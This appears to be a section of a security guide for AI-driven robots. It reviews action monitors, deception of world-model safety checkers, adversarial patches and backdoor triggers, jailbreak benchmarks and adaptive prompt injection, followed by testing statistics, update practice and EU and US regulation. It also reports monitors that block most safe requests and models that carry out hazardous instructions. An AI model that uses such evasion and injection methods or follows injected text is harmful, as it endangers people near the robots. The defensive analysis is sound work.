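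| Monitor | Attacks in which it intervened | Attacks that ended in harm | Safe requests it interrupted | Safe tasks completed | Its computing time per safe task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 47.7% | – | 64.8% | – |
| AgentSpec (fixed rules for each action) | 19.5% | 35.6% | 3.4% | 63.8% | Almost none |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision (checks the plan) | 55.6% | 21.2% | 21.7% | 53.0% | Under 1 s |
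| EMBGuard (checks the plan) | 62.0% | 19.6% | 31.1% | 45.8% | Under 1 s |
| RoboSafe (a language model checks each action) | 92.8% | 5.8% | 91.0% | 11.3% | 22.8 s |

RoboSafe prevented the most harm, but it interrupted safe requests almost as often as attacks. Refusing nine requests in ten at random would have worked about as well. AgentSpec hardly affected useful work but let through most of the attacks.

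Llama Guard did better when it checked the user's request before the agent made a plan. Used this way, it interrupted only 2.7% of safe requests, and 20.1% of attacks ended in harm. Giving Llama Guard and EMBGuard the camera image as well as the text made both miss more attacks. Wang and colleagues suggest that an ordinary household scene makes a dangerous request look more innocent.

The ranking was the same with another planner, DeepSeek-V3.2. But all the attacks came through the user's instructions, so the results don't show how the monitors would handle an attack written on a sign. The attackers also tried to fool the agent and didn't adapt their methods to each monitor.

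A monitor that catches simple attacks can miss attacks designed to evade it. *Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) covers a monitor that checks whether a robot's actions match its written plan. When set to allow 10% false alarms, it caught every attack that simply swapped one object for another in the written reasoning, but only 6.7% of attacks designed to evade it. An alarm that went off at random 10% of the time would have caught more of the evasive attacks. The monitor caught 19% to 38% of attacks that altered camera images.

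A monitor is also weaker if it relies on the AI model's internal representation of its surroundings. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) had software steer a simulated ball through a maze with a block in a random place. They compared safety filters that each accepted about 2% of dangerous moves. When the filter used the steering software's internal summary of the camera images, the ball reached 39% of reachable goals, down from 72% with no filter. The summary had left out the block, so the filter couldn't distinguish moves that would hit it from safe ones, and rejected many safe moves.

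That filter also accepted 15.3% of the dangerous moves caused by the block, compared with 2% of dangerous moves overall. A filter that processed the images separately accepted 2.9% of the moves caused by the block, and the ball still reached 72% of its goals. The test used one simple maze with no attacker, but the result is a good reason to give a safety controller its own perception. It also shows that a low overall miss rate can hide a much higher rate for one important hazard. A second copy of the same monitor wouldn't help, because it would miss the same hazards.

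A monitor's value also depends on what the machine does after an alarm, so *RESCUE* (2026) evaluates monitors together with the interventions they trigger. A check that can only refuse actions can't replace a trusted backup controller. If a robot arm is holding a heavy object over someone, refusing its next movement leaves the object there. *PIER* (2026) describes such a check for robot arms and explicitly doesn't claim to provide a backup controller.

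### When the safety checker is deceived

Some monitors use a world model, a learned model that predicts the result of a robot's action. The monitor approves the action if the prediction contains no collision. Such a monitor can detect dangers that a fixed rule would miss, but it can also approve a dangerous action if the prediction is wrong.

A world model can fail without an attacker. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a robot loses track of an obstacle hidden from its camera. The model predicts a clear path, and the robot starts to brake too late.

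Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI*, list four ways to deceive a checker of this kind:

- **False observations:** the attacker hides an obstacle, so the prediction starts from the wrong scene.
- **Wrong physics:** the model starts from the right scene but misjudges something like friction or weight.
- **Altered rules:** the prediction is accurate, but the attacker has changed the rules for judging it.
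- **False confidence:** the model is overconfident in an unfamiliar situation, so the checker approves an action it should have refused.

In their example, a sticker near a glass door corrupts the robot's view, so the checker predicts three seconds of clear space and the robot drives into the door. They recommend measuring how often a checker predicts that an unsafe action is safe. A test that measures only whether the robot completes its task could miss these errors.

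Some robot models predict the future and choose the action together. *BadWAM* (Li, Yang and Wang, 2026) shows that inspecting the prediction is an unreliable way to check the action. In simulation, small changes to the camera images cut one model's success rate from 96.5% to 43.1%. A second version of the attack changed the action while keeping the predicted future close to normal, so someone inspecting only the prediction might notice nothing wrong. Both versions require an attacker who can replace the robot's digital camera images, and the paper doesn't claim that a printed pattern would have the same effect.

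*Attacking the Trusted Imagination* (Chen, Ji and Guo, 2026) describes an attack on a planner that predicts the results of several possible actions and picks the best one. On one simulated task, altered images reduced success from 11 in 20 attempts to 1 in 20. Random noise of the same strength did not reduce success.

In a follow-up test, the planner used strongly altered images only to compare the possible actions, and normal images to carry out its choice. It succeeded 12 times in 20, so most of the damage came from the altered images the robot used while acting. The experiment is good evidence that the robot's vision is fragile, but it only weakly supports the claim that deceiving the planner's comparison was enough to make it fail.

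Chen and colleagues also built a detector for corrupted predictions. At a 5% false alarm rate, it caught 62% of corrupted predictions at the weakest setting tested and all of them at stronger settings. One adapted attack got past the detector while keeping 56% of the original corruption, so the results don't fully support their conclusion that an attacker can avoid detection only by giving up the attack. They tested the adapted attacks on only four tasks and didn't measure whether the remaining corruption would cause an accident.

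*When World Models Lie* (2026) describes a filter that compares a world model's predictions with later observations and becomes more cautious when they disagree. This should help with ordinary prediction errors, but an attacker who controls the camera images can falsify the observations too. A robot can reasonably use a world model as an additional reason to stop, but the model's predictions should never override a safety controller with separate sensors.

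### What an agent may do without a connection

*Disconnected but resilient* (Meyer and Larmanjat, 2026) recommends that a cloud-based agent that loses its connection switch to a smaller model on the device and keep the details of its current task. It also recommends fixed safety limits between the model and its tools, and a way to halt the agent while it is offline. Meyer and Larmanjat work for Google Cloud, which sells products for this purpose, but their advice is sensible.

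An attacker could also exploit the switch. A smaller model may be easier to deceive, and anyone who can jam the radio link can choose when it takes over. The local model should therefore have fewer permissions than the cloud model. It could finish an authorised job within limits that the machine enforces locally, but it shouldn't accept new kinds of work, enter new areas, change its own limits or install software. The operator also needs to set a time limit that ends no later than the agent's credentials expire.

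| Agent | What it should do when the connection fails | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Warehouse robot | Continue to the last place the fleet manager released, then stop | Standing still is usually safe there, but a blocked aisle delays other robots |
| Hospital delivery robot | Continue slowly until clear of doors, lifts and bed routes, then stop and alert staff | A robot in a doorway could delay a patient |
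| Surgical robot with a remote surgeon | Turn off the cutting energy, hold still and hand over to the bedside surgeon | Continuing without the surgeon is dangerous, and so is leaving an instrument in the patient |
| Surgical robot with a surgeon in the room | Continue, if the controls and video are local | The operation doesn't need the outside link |
| Robotaxi | Continue to a safe place off the road, then stop | Stopping in a traffic lane could cause a crash |
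| Software-only agent | Finish or undo the current step, then pause | A half-completed payment or patient record could cause harm later |

A machine should stop if standing still won't hurt anyone or block something urgent. Otherwise, it should continue to a better place, provided its sensors and brakes still work. It should hand over control only when a capable person is close enough to take it. A robotaxi that loses both its cameras and its connection may have to brake in its lane, because driving blind to the roadside would be worse.

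When the connection returns, the machine should reject commands that arrive late, as a surgical robot should after a failed video link. It should then report its position and what it did while offline, and wait for new instructions.

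## Deciding whether protection carries over to a new setting

Before a robot starts work at a new site, someone has to find out which of its old protections still work there and decide whether they are enough.

### The procedure

1. Compare the old and new threat models. Mark the threats that appear in both and the ones that are new.
2. For each threat in both, work out what the old protection relied on. Cross out any protection that needed equipment, staff or a network that isn't moving.
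3. Test the remaining protections at the new site, using the attacks they are meant to stop.
4. List every threat that has no protection with a passed test.
5. Approve the move, restrict it or refuse it.

The second step is probably the easiest to get wrong, because few sites write down what each protection relies on. For example, if a warehouse's message broker blocks forged orders before they reach a robot, the robot never acts on them and may seem well protected itself.

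The measure of the result is

coverage = threats with a protection that passed its test at this site ÷ threats on this site's list

A threat with two working protections still counts once.

In an invented example, a company wants to move a load-carrying robot from a warehouse to a hospital. The warehouse's threat list has 20 entries, and the company has tested protections against 18 of them, so coverage is 90%. The hospital's list has 24 threats. Fourteen of them are also on the warehouse's list, and the robot was protected against 12 of those in the warehouse. But the protections against five of the 12 relied on warehouse equipment: a fence, a private radio network, the message broker, a gate that stopped the robots when someone entered an aisle, and a stop button in a staffed control room. That leaves protections against seven of the hospital's 24 threats, so coverage there is about 29%.

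| Threats on the hospital's list | Number | What the hospital has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Protection travels with the robot | 7 | Test it on site |
| Protection relied on warehouse equipment | 5 | Replace it, then test |
| The warehouse never had a protection | 2 | Find one, or accept the risk |
| New at the hospital | 10 | Find one, or accept the risk |

Even 29% is a forecast until the hospital runs the tests. If the robot's laser scanner missed the thin poles of drip stands, coverage would fall to 6 ÷ 24, or 25%.

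With so many gaps, the hospital shouldn't approve the move as it stands. It could restrict the robot to a staff-only basement corridor. If eight of the ten new threats involve patients or visitors, this removes them and raises coverage from 29% to 7 ÷ 16, or 44%. If the hospital then replaces the five lost protections and adds one more, coverage reaches 13 ÷ 16, or 81%. About 15 of the 52 percentage points gained come from keeping the robot away from patients and visitors, and the rest come from better protection. The restriction therefore needs its own test. A locked door that the robot's credential can't open would enforce it better than an instruction telling the model to stay in the basement.

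The hospital should refuse the move if it still has no working protection against a threat that could seriously injure someone, and no practical restriction would remove that threat.

### Why the percentage can't decide alone

Coverage gives every threat the same weight, so a site with lower coverage could be safer. For example, a site with 60% coverage whose only gaps concern delivery statistics would be safer than a site with 96% coverage whose single gap lets an attacker park the robot across the resuscitation team's route.

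Feng and colleagues offer a five-grade severity scale, adapted from a white paper by the security company DarkNavy, that helps with this:

- Grade 1: an anomaly in data or a model, with no effect on the task.
- Grade 2: the task suffers but recovers, and the robot makes no unsafe movement.
- Grade 3: the robot makes a limited unintended movement within its safety limits, staff can stop it normally, and it causes no injury or damage.
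- Grade 4: the robot breaks its safety limits, comes close to hurting someone, or causes minor injury or damage.
- Grade 5: death, severe injury or comparable irreversible harm.

A sensible rule would allow no gaps at grades 4 and 5, whatever the percentage. Feng and colleagues recommend reporting the worst result that testers could reproduce and labelling the imagined worst case separately. They also recommend a separate record of whether independent safety mechanisms worked. That record is particularly useful when an agent moves to a new setting, because if a gate kept an attack at grade 3 in the warehouse, the same attack could reach grade 4 or 5 in a hospital that has no gate.

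A list that leaves out threats also makes the percentage too high. If the hospital had reused the warehouse's entries without adding the ten new threats or checking what the protections relied on, it would have calculated 12 ÷ 14, or 86%, instead of 29%, though the robot would be no safer. Two sites' percentages are therefore hard to compare unless the same people wrote both lists with the same care.

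One failure can also disable several protections. If four of the hospital's seven run on the same computer, an attacker who takes over that computer cuts coverage from 29% to 12.5% (3 of 24). Shared dependencies can also be less obvious. Liu and colleagues warn in their survey of attack surfaces that an "independent" checker may share the planner's weakness if both use the same family of models, similar prompts or the same corrupted picture of the world. For each protection, the team should list the computers, sensors, certificates and models it needs, then look for any that appear more than once.

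### Testing from the attack to the physical result

Liu and colleagues divide an attack into four stages: the model accepts the malicious aim, the plan changes, the software produces commands that the robot can execute, and the physical result follows. The separate success rates for the plan and the result are:

planning success = trials in which the plan serves the attacker ÷ all trials

execution success = trials that end in the attacker's physical goal ÷ all trials

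Suppose testers put up a sign telling the linen robot to leave its load against a fire door. In 100 trials, the robot changes its plan 45 times and blocks the door 12 times. The hospital needs to know why the robot didn't block the door the other 33 times it changed its plan. An independent check that stopped the robot from unloading there is a protection, but a failure to find the door is not, because the next software version may fix it.

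*When Prompts Control Robots* (Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi, 2026) counts both the harmful actions a model attempted and those a simulated robot completed. It also sorts each run by whether the attacker's goal and the user's task succeeded, and classifies a run where both fail as denial of service. An ordinary attack success rate would count that run as a successful defense, even though the user's task failed.

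In one study, a team of robots shared a planner that chose actions for all of them in one model call, so malicious text aimed at one robot could affect its teammates. Giving each robot a separate call reduced the attackers' success but didn't eliminate it. A company that tested one robot alone in a warehouse would need to test it again before adding it to a hospital's robot team.

Testing should start in a simulator, where testers can repeat an attack thousands of times without hurting anyone. The simulated robot has to act, observe the result and act again. Li and colleagues recalculated their image attack each time the robot replanned, since a small error in one movement may cause a failure only several movements later. But Feng and colleagues point out that simulators commonly assume well-calibrated sensors, fixed delays and simplified contact between objects. Simulators also reset after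 each trial, so they don't show whether a real robot could recover.

The next step is to test the real robot in a closed area. Liu and colleagues recommend low speed and force, soft targets, safety cages and an independent emergency stop. *AttackVLA* shows how much results can change between simulation and a real robot. The benchmark tested attacks on three vision-language-action models in simulation, then tested three of those attacks on a real Franka arm in a total of 200 trials.

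| Attack on the π0-fast model | Success in simulation | Success on the real arm |
|---|---|---|
| Printed patch that disrupts the task | 25% | 42.5% |
| Visual trigger that makes the gripper open | 94% | 20% |
| Trigger that starts a movement of the attacker's choice | 48% | 50% |

The tasks differed between simulation and the real arm, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of hardware. The patch result is also weaker than it looks because it counts every failed task as a successful attack. In the third experiment, the real arm completed only 60% of its tasks when no trigger was present. If the arm in the patch experiment was about as unreliable, most of its 42.5% failure rate could have occurred without the patch. Testers therefore need to run the same tasks without the attack.

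One defence in *AttackVLA* added a protective instruction to every command. This reduced the success rate of the attacker's trigger from 75% to zero, but it also reduced the success rate on ordinary tasks to zero. A hospital should therefore record completed deliveries, unnecessary stops and delays as well as the attacks that a defence blocks.

*When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) gives reasons why patches designed in simulation often do worse on a real robot. Real scenes have more clutter, blur and distortion, and the robot's motion smoothing can partly correct a bad command. A hospital shouldn't rely on either effect without testing, because a patch may work better in a tidy, brightly lit corridor than in a cluttered laboratory.

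The last tests take place at the hospital, with patients and visitors kept away. In a survey of world models, Liu and colleagues note that an attack's success depends on the robot's pose and body, the viewpoint, the lighting, the layout and the map. Testers should therefore try the same sign at different heights, by day and at night, and near glass doors and lifts. They should also disconnect the network and time how long staff take to respond. A protection counts towards coverage only after these tests.

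### What the main benchmarks found

Benchmarks can help a hospital choose which attacks to try and which models to avoid, but a score from a different setting, such as a kitchen, can't establish coverage in the hospital. Many benchmarks don't measure security at all. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) notes that the usual leaderboards still rank robot models mainly by whether they reach the goal, not by what they hit on the way.

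*Look Before You Jump In* (Chang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared how well models recognize danger with how safely they act. Its benchmark, LBJ-Bench, has 91 simulated household scenes with a hazard, such as a cat in the path of a microwave door, and 12 similar scenes without one. In the hazardous scenes, the only safe response is not to carry out the instruction. Twelve general models controlled a simulated robot by calling movement tools, and the benchmark used the simulator's records to determine whether harm had occurred. In a separate test, the same models only had to answer whether the instruction was risky.

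| Model | Called the instruction risky | Refused safely when in control | Caused harm | Failed for other reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 72.2% | 26.0% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87.9% | 72.2% | 23.8% | 4.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 89.0% | 56.8% | 39.2% | 4.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 95.6% | 12.8% | 63.4% | 23.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 92.7% | 3.3% | 2.9% | 93.8% |

GPT-6 Luna recognised more of the dangers than Fable 5.2 but caused more than twice as much harm, so asking a model whether it understands the hospital's hazards is not an adequate test. Qwen caused the least harm of the five models only because it could hardly do anything.

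Across all twelve models tested in LBJ-Bench, the harm rate was highest (49.7%) when the instruction sounded ordinary and only the scene made it dangerous, compared with 25.2% when the wording revealed the harm. A robot that moves between sites faces this problem because a routine warehouse instruction can be dangerous in a hospital ward. Disguising the instructions made little difference overall, so the benchmark is better evidence about hazards than about attackers. The simulator did not model heat or breakage, and it counted harm when objects reached a dangerous arrangement.

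*RoboJailBench* (Yeke, Cai and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing whether a defence carries over. It pairs each of 590 images with one harmful and one harmless request, and tries four jailbreak methods on Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6. For three of the six image sets, the table gives the average share of attacks that failed. The two defences are "Google Prompt" and RoboGuard.

| Images | No defence | Google Prompt | RoboGuard | Best attack's success against Google Prompt |
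|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robo2VLM, robot manipulation | 81.0% | 95.0% | 83.5% | 12% |
| RH20T, manipulation with close contact | 39.8% | 51.5% | 45.8% | 100% |
| Nvidia driving scenes | 57.5% | 54.5% | 63.5% | 100% |

On the same model, Google Prompt blocked 95% of attacks in Robo2VLM but about half in each of the other two sets. Both the images and the requests differed between sets, and either could explain the gap. It isn't simply a difference between robot arms and cars, because RH20T, one of the two sets with weaker protection, also shows robot arms. Anyone who had tested the defence only on Robo2VLM would have greatly overestimated how well it protected the model on the other two.

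The averages also overstate the protection, because an attacker would use the attack that works best. On the driving images, two of the four attacks never worked against Google Prompt, one worked 82% of the time and one always worked. Yeke and colleagues used still images and asked the model only to accept or deny each request, so their results cover the first of the four stages but no movement.

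*RedPhys* (2026) tested 12 attacks and three defences on 13 models that reason about physical scenes. None of the defences gave general protection, and neither did a larger model or extra training in physical reasoning. In Wang and colleagues' comparison of action monitors, GPT-4o judged the outcome of some tasks in which it was also the robot's planner. LBJ-Bench uses simulator records instead, which is a better design because a model that misunderstands a scene may also misjudge what happened in it.

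### What 300 trials without a failure can show

Suppose the hospital tries 300 attacks on site and the protection stops all of them. The true failure rate could still be above zero. If each attack succeeds with probability p, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no successes is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

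The hospital can therefore be 95% confident that such attacks succeed less than about 1% of the time. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives a quick approximation of this upper limit.

| Trials, all without a successful attack | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Nagaraja and colleagues ran each of their attacks five times, which is enough to show that an attack can work but too few to show that a defence works. A single success in 300 trials would raise the 95% upper bound on the attack's success rate to about 1.6%.

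An attack success rate of 1% may still be too high. An attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, and a visitor could leave a sign on a wall that a robot passes 100 times a week.

The trials also have to be independent, and repeated ones often aren't. Suppose the hospital's 300 trials used ten signs 30 times each, and each sign either always works or never does. The hospital would effectively have only ten trials, and the upper bound would be 26%. Testing 300 different signs in varied places would give much better evidence than testing one sign 300 times.

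### Attackers who adapt

The 1% bound applies only to attacks drawn from the same source as the test attacks, so it doesn't cover an attacker who studies the defence and looks for something the testers didn't try. An agent could resist 99.9% of all possible signs and still fail every time against an attacker who has found one that works.

*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, gives recent evidence of this. It cites work from 2025 in which adaptive attacks got past twelve defences that had stopped almost all fixed attacks. By autumn 2026, fewer than 1% of the attacks people had devised in a public contest succeeded against recent Gemini models and some Claude models, so the problem might have seemed nearly solved.

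The Google DeepMind team then built a stronger attacker. Teams of AI agents proposed malicious text, saw how the target responded, and shared notes and their best attempts. The tests covered 100 simulated office-style scenarios. In one, a user books a tutoring session, and text in the booking system's reply gets the model to record someone's vital signs instead. The attackers' goals were mostly harmless actions like this, so to pass, a model had to ignore instructions from an untrusted source rather than just recognise something malicious.

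The attackers succeeded even against models that had looked robust, and all the targets did worse as the attacking model became more capable. Kurakin and colleagues turned off the protections outside the Gemini models and scored only the model's next action, so their results apply to the models and not to complete products, let alone robots. The results still show that a fixed set of attacks can make a weak defence look strong.

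A physical attacker gets fewer attempts, because someone would probably notice a visitor trying 500 signs in a corridor. This limit offers less protection if the attacker can buy the same robot, or rent the same model, and practise elsewhere. The hospital's testers should have the same chance to practise, seeing how the defence responds and changing their attacks until they succeed or run out of an agreed budget. If they fail, they can report "no success after two weeks and 5,000 attempts", which is useful but doesn't give the probability that an attack will succeed.

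*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends reporting the versions of the model and its surrounding software, the permissions, the computing budget and the exact trust boundary with any security claim. Without these details, operators at the next site can't tell whether the test behind the claim applies to their installation.

*CertVLA* (2026) describes a defence that can mathematically certify some robot tasks against any visual attack confined to a bounded part of the image, including attacks nobody has thought of yet. It was designed for patches and altered object surfaces, and its tests included a real two-armed robot. The certificate wouldn't cover a spoken command or a stolen credential.

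### When to decide again

An approval applies to one combination of model, robot body, network, suppliers, task and people. A change to any of them requires a new decision on whether the protection still holds, even if the robot stays in the same building.

| Change | Example | What to check again |
|---|---|---|
| Model | A newer planner replaces the old one | Responses to signs, speech and hazards; task success |
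| Body | A heavier arm, or a camera in a higher position | Speed and force limits, stopping distance, camera-based checks |
| Network | The robot joins Wi-Fi that office computers also use | Who can reach it, and what it does when the link fails |
| Supplier | A different company runs the cloud planner | Who can change the software, see the video or log in |
| Task | The robot carries medicine as well as linen | Permissions, and the severity of each threat |
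| People nearby | A children's clinic opens beside a staff-only corridor | Restrictions that relied on trained staff, and the safe state |

Even an upgrade to a better model requires a new decision about whether protection carries over. Chang and colleagues trained the robot model π0.5 on harmless demonstrations so that it could do more of the tasks in their benchmark. Its harm rate rose from 19.0% to 34.6% because it could also complete more of the dangerous instructions. Changing models can also make an attack less effective. In *AttackVLA*, the patch that disrupted every task on OpenVLA disrupted about a quarter on π0-fast. The hospital won't know whether its own result has improved or worsened until it repeats the tests.

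Staff are most likely to miss a change in who is near the robot, because it involves no work on the robot itself. A building manager who opens a corridor to the public may not know that the robot's approval depended on the corridor staying closed. The approval should list its conditions in plain words, and the people who control those conditions should have a copy.

An approval also needs an expiry date, because attackers can get a more capable model even if nothing changes at the hospital. Fu and colleagues' patch worked about three times as well as earlier ones, which shows how quickly a set of test attacks can become too easy. Six months seems a reasonable limit for an agent that reads signs or takes spoken orders, while a simple robot on a closed network could keep its approval longer.

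If the team has recorded what each protection relies on, it can retest only the protections affected by a change. A new Wi-Fi network requires tests only of the protections that use the network. A new model affects far more of them, but the hospital still doesn't have to retest those that don't depend on the model, such as the lock on the basement door.

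## Updates, repairs and incident reports

An update changes the model or software that a site has approved, so it can break a protection as well as add one, but leaving a known flaw in place is also risky. A company that runs the same agent at many sites has to find out which machines have the flaw, then weigh these risks for each site.

### Keeping an inventory

An inventory should have an entry for every machine, listing:

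- the body, including its tools, camera positions and safety settings
- the AI model and any tuning files added to it
- all other software, including components from suppliers
- the site, the networks the machine joins and the suppliers who can log in
- the tests behind its approval, and the date when the manufacturer will stop providing updates

A software bill of materials lists the components in a product's software. Without one, a hospital can't tell whether a flaw in a wheeled base affects the disinfection robot built on it. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024), known as the Cyber Resilience Act, will require manufacturers to produce this list and let authorities request it. Buyers have no general right to see it, so they should ask for it in the contract.

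When installing updates, operators can easily overlook robots that move between sites. A robot that spends three months in a storeroom with a flat battery will have old software when it returns to service. The site's server should not give it credentials until someone has updated it.

### Signed updates, staged release and a way back

The manufacturer signs each update with a private key, and the robot checks the signature before installing it. The signed file should also state its version number and the robot body it is for. Otherwise, an attacker could get a robot to install the settings for a different arm, or a genuine old version with a known flaw.

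Many devices keep two copies of their software. A robot with this design installs the update over the spare copy while parked, restarts from it and runs a self-test. If the test fails, it restarts from the old copy. Staff should rehearse going back to the old copy on a robot that has been working with the new one for a while, because the old copy may be unable to read maps or notes that the new one has saved.

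Letting a robot return to earlier software conflicts with the rule against installing old versions. One compromise is to allow a return only to the previous version, and have the manufacturer withdraw that option if attackers start exploiting a flaw in that version. A robot that needs to go back must then get a repaired copy of the previous version or stay out of service.

Releasing an update in stages limits the damage from a bad one, but a small first stage can easily miss a fault. If an update causes a fault in 2% of robots, the chance of seeing it at least once among n robots is

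1 − 0.98ⁿ

If a fault affects one robot in 50, releasing an update to five robots first has about a 10% chance of revealing it, and releasing it to 150 has about a 95% chance. Even 150 warehouse robots would not reveal a fault that occurs only in hospital lifts, so the first stage of the release should include every kind of setting and robot body. The later stages can't be too slow, because attackers can compare the new software with the old to find the flaw that the update fixes.

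### One flaw at three sites

In a hypothetical example, a company supplies 40 robots to a warehouse, six linen robots and a camera-holding surgical robot to a hospital, and 12 self-driving vans to a vehicle depot. All use the same remote-maintenance program, which accepts commands without checking who sent them. At 9 a.m. on Monday, the company finds reliable evidence that an intruder has used this flaw to control three warehouse robots. It has a fix by Wednesday.

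| Machines | Isolate on Monday | Keep running | Update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three compromised warehouse robots | Cut motor power and all network links | Their computers, until investigators have copied the memory | Reinstall everything from signed files and issue new credentials |
| Other 37 warehouse robots | Block the maintenance program | Deliveries, if the logs show no intrusion | Two on Wednesday night, then the rest between shifts |
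| Linen robots | Block the maintenance program and keep the robots off shared Wi-Fi | Urgent linen, using staff and trolleys if necessary | One on Thursday night, then the others after tests with doors and lifts |
| Surgical robot | Disconnect it from the network between operations | Any operation in progress, using local controls | After the manufacturer's medical-device checks and a takeover rehearsal |
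| Vans | Keep them parked and block the maintenance program | Charging, and urgent trips in ordinary vans | One van after track tests and any approval needed under UN Regulation 156, then the rest |

The three compromised robots need a full reinstallation because an ordinary update would run on a computer the intruder may still control. Taking them out of service leaves the warehouse with 7.5% fewer robots, which is worth it to preserve the evidence. Disconnecting the surgical robot in the middle of an operation could be more dangerous than leaving the flaw in place for another hour.

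Blocking the maintenance program also blocks the usual route for updates, so each site needs another way to receive them, such as a local server or a technician with a signed copy. If an update makes the linen robots stall at lifts, the hospital can return to the previous version only while the maintenance program remains blocked.

### The Vision 60 flaws

Sometimes there is no fix to install. INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (October 2025) described three flaws in the American company's robot dog. The worst, with a severity score of 9.2 out of 10, was that the robot's control messages had no encryption or authentication. An attacker could record them, imitate the operator's tablet and take full control. Another flaw let someone plug a Wi-Fi access point into the robot and join its internal network.

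In July 2026, INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2026) added three flaws in version 5.5.0 of the robot's mobile app. Besides the missing login, they affect the operator's control in two ways:

- CVE-2026-12990 (7.7) lets an attacker with a modified app join the operator's session, watch live video and partly interact with the robot. The operator stays connected and may not notice.
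- CVE-2026-12991 (8.7) lets an attacker on the local network intercept messages, disconnect the operator and prevent them from regaining control.

The second is especially dangerous because an operator who has lost the connection can't use the tablet to stop the robot. A site that uses a Vision 60 near people needs a way to stop it that doesn't depend on that connection.

INCIBE reported no fix for either group of flaws when it published them. Its 2025 advisory still listed none in July 2026, and OpenCVE's record of the missing login, *CVE-2026-12989* (2026), didn't mention one when last updated on 27 July. The flaws may have been fixed anyway, because public records can lag behind repairs, as CISA's did for Brightpick. An owner should ask Ghost Robotics whether the exact version installed is fixed and, until it confirms this, keep the robot off shared networks and guard its ports.

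Researchers at two organisations found the 2025 flaws, and INCIBE coordinated their publication. A manufacturer can make it easier to report flaws by publishing a security contact, promising not to sue people who test in good faith, and agreeing on a publication date with them. It also needs someone who can reproduce a flaw on every type of machine that uses the software. In the EU, anyone will also be able to report a flaw or a near miss voluntarily through a platform run by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions*, updated in August 2026, says this option will open some time after 11 September.

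### Which agents the Cyber Resilience Act covers

The EU Cyber Resilience Act covers connected hardware and software sold commercially in the EU. According to Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), most of its duties apply from 11 December 2027, but manufacturers have had to report certain flaws and incidents since 11 September 2026. The reporting duties also apply to products already on the market.

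| Agent | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Warehouse robot or hospital linen robot | Yes | It is a connected product |
| The manufacturer's cloud service for controlling that robot | Yes | The robot needs it for one of its functions |
| Commercial agent installed on an office computer | Yes | Software counts as a product |
| Agent offered only as an online service | Usually not | A separate EU directive covers cloud services |
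| Surgical robot | No | The Medical Device Regulation applies |
| Self-driving car or van | No | Vehicle approval rules apply |
| Robot made only for defence | No | The Act excludes it |

The law that applies depends on the product, not the building where it is used. A linen robot doesn't become a medical device when it enters a hospital, but a surgical robot with the same AI model falls under different rules.

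A security repair usually doesn't count as a "substantial modification" under the Act, but a new feature can if it increases the cybersecurity risk and the manufacturer's original assessment didn't allow for it. The European Union gives the example of adding a new kind of input to an application. Adding voice control to a warehouse robot so that it can work in a hospital might therefore qualify.

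### Different reporting duties for one flaw

The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* requires a manufacturer to report a flaw once it has reliable evidence that an attacker has exploited it. The manufacturer must also report severe security incidents. An early warning is due within 24 hours, a full notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. For a severe incident, the final report is due within a month.

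In the invented case, the early warning is due by 9 a.m. on Tuesday, before the fix exists. The company can meet that deadline because ENISA requires little more at that stage than the manufacturer's name, the product and a title. By Thursday morning, the company has to describe the flaw, the attack and what users can do. The final report must cover the severity, the impact and the fix, and identify the attacker if the company knows who it was.

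The same company has different duties for its other machines:

| Product or event | What triggers a report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Warehouse and linen robots | Evidence of exploitation, or a severe incident | 24 hours for the first report |
| Surgical robot | An incident that seriously harmed a patient or could have done so | Usually 15 days, and less for a death |
| Vans | Monitoring for attacks under UN Regulation 155 | At least once a year |
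| Leak of personal data from any of them | A likely risk to the people concerned | 72 hours to the data protection authority |

The intruder didn't touch the surgical robot, so there is no patient incident to report. But if the flaw could cause serious harm, the company must tell the medical-device authorities about the repair, normally before making it. The company needs to check its whole inventory for the flaw on the first day. Otherwise, the warehouse robot team could meet its 24-hour deadline while the surgical team knows nothing about the flaw.

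### The US restriction on foreign-made robots

The United States takes a different approach based on where a robot is made. Most electronic devices need authorisation from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) before anyone can import or sell them there. On 28 July 2026, the FCC (2026) added foreign-produced "advanced robotic devices" to its Covered List, which blocks authorisation for new models. The restriction followed a decision by national security agencies and doesn't affect federal purchases.

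According to K&L Gates' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026), the listing covers networked mobile robots over 4.4 pounds (2 kg) that can sense their surroundings, including humanoids, robot dogs and many vacuum cleaners. It excludes road vehicles, surgical robots and fixed arms. A robot counts as domestic only if it is made in the US and more than 65% of its components by cost are American, so the listing also affects American companies that manufacture abroad.

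The agencies cited three cases as evidence: the flaw that exposed thousands of home vacuums, the 2025 Bluetooth attack on Unitree robots, and a report of an apparent backdoor in robot dogs. The first two are good evidence of poor security, but a US manufacturer could make the same mistakes. The third is more relevant to the agencies' concern about foreign control, because Axios' *Trump administration bans Chinese hardware with eye on AI race* (2026) reports that Unitree installed the apparent backdoor itself.

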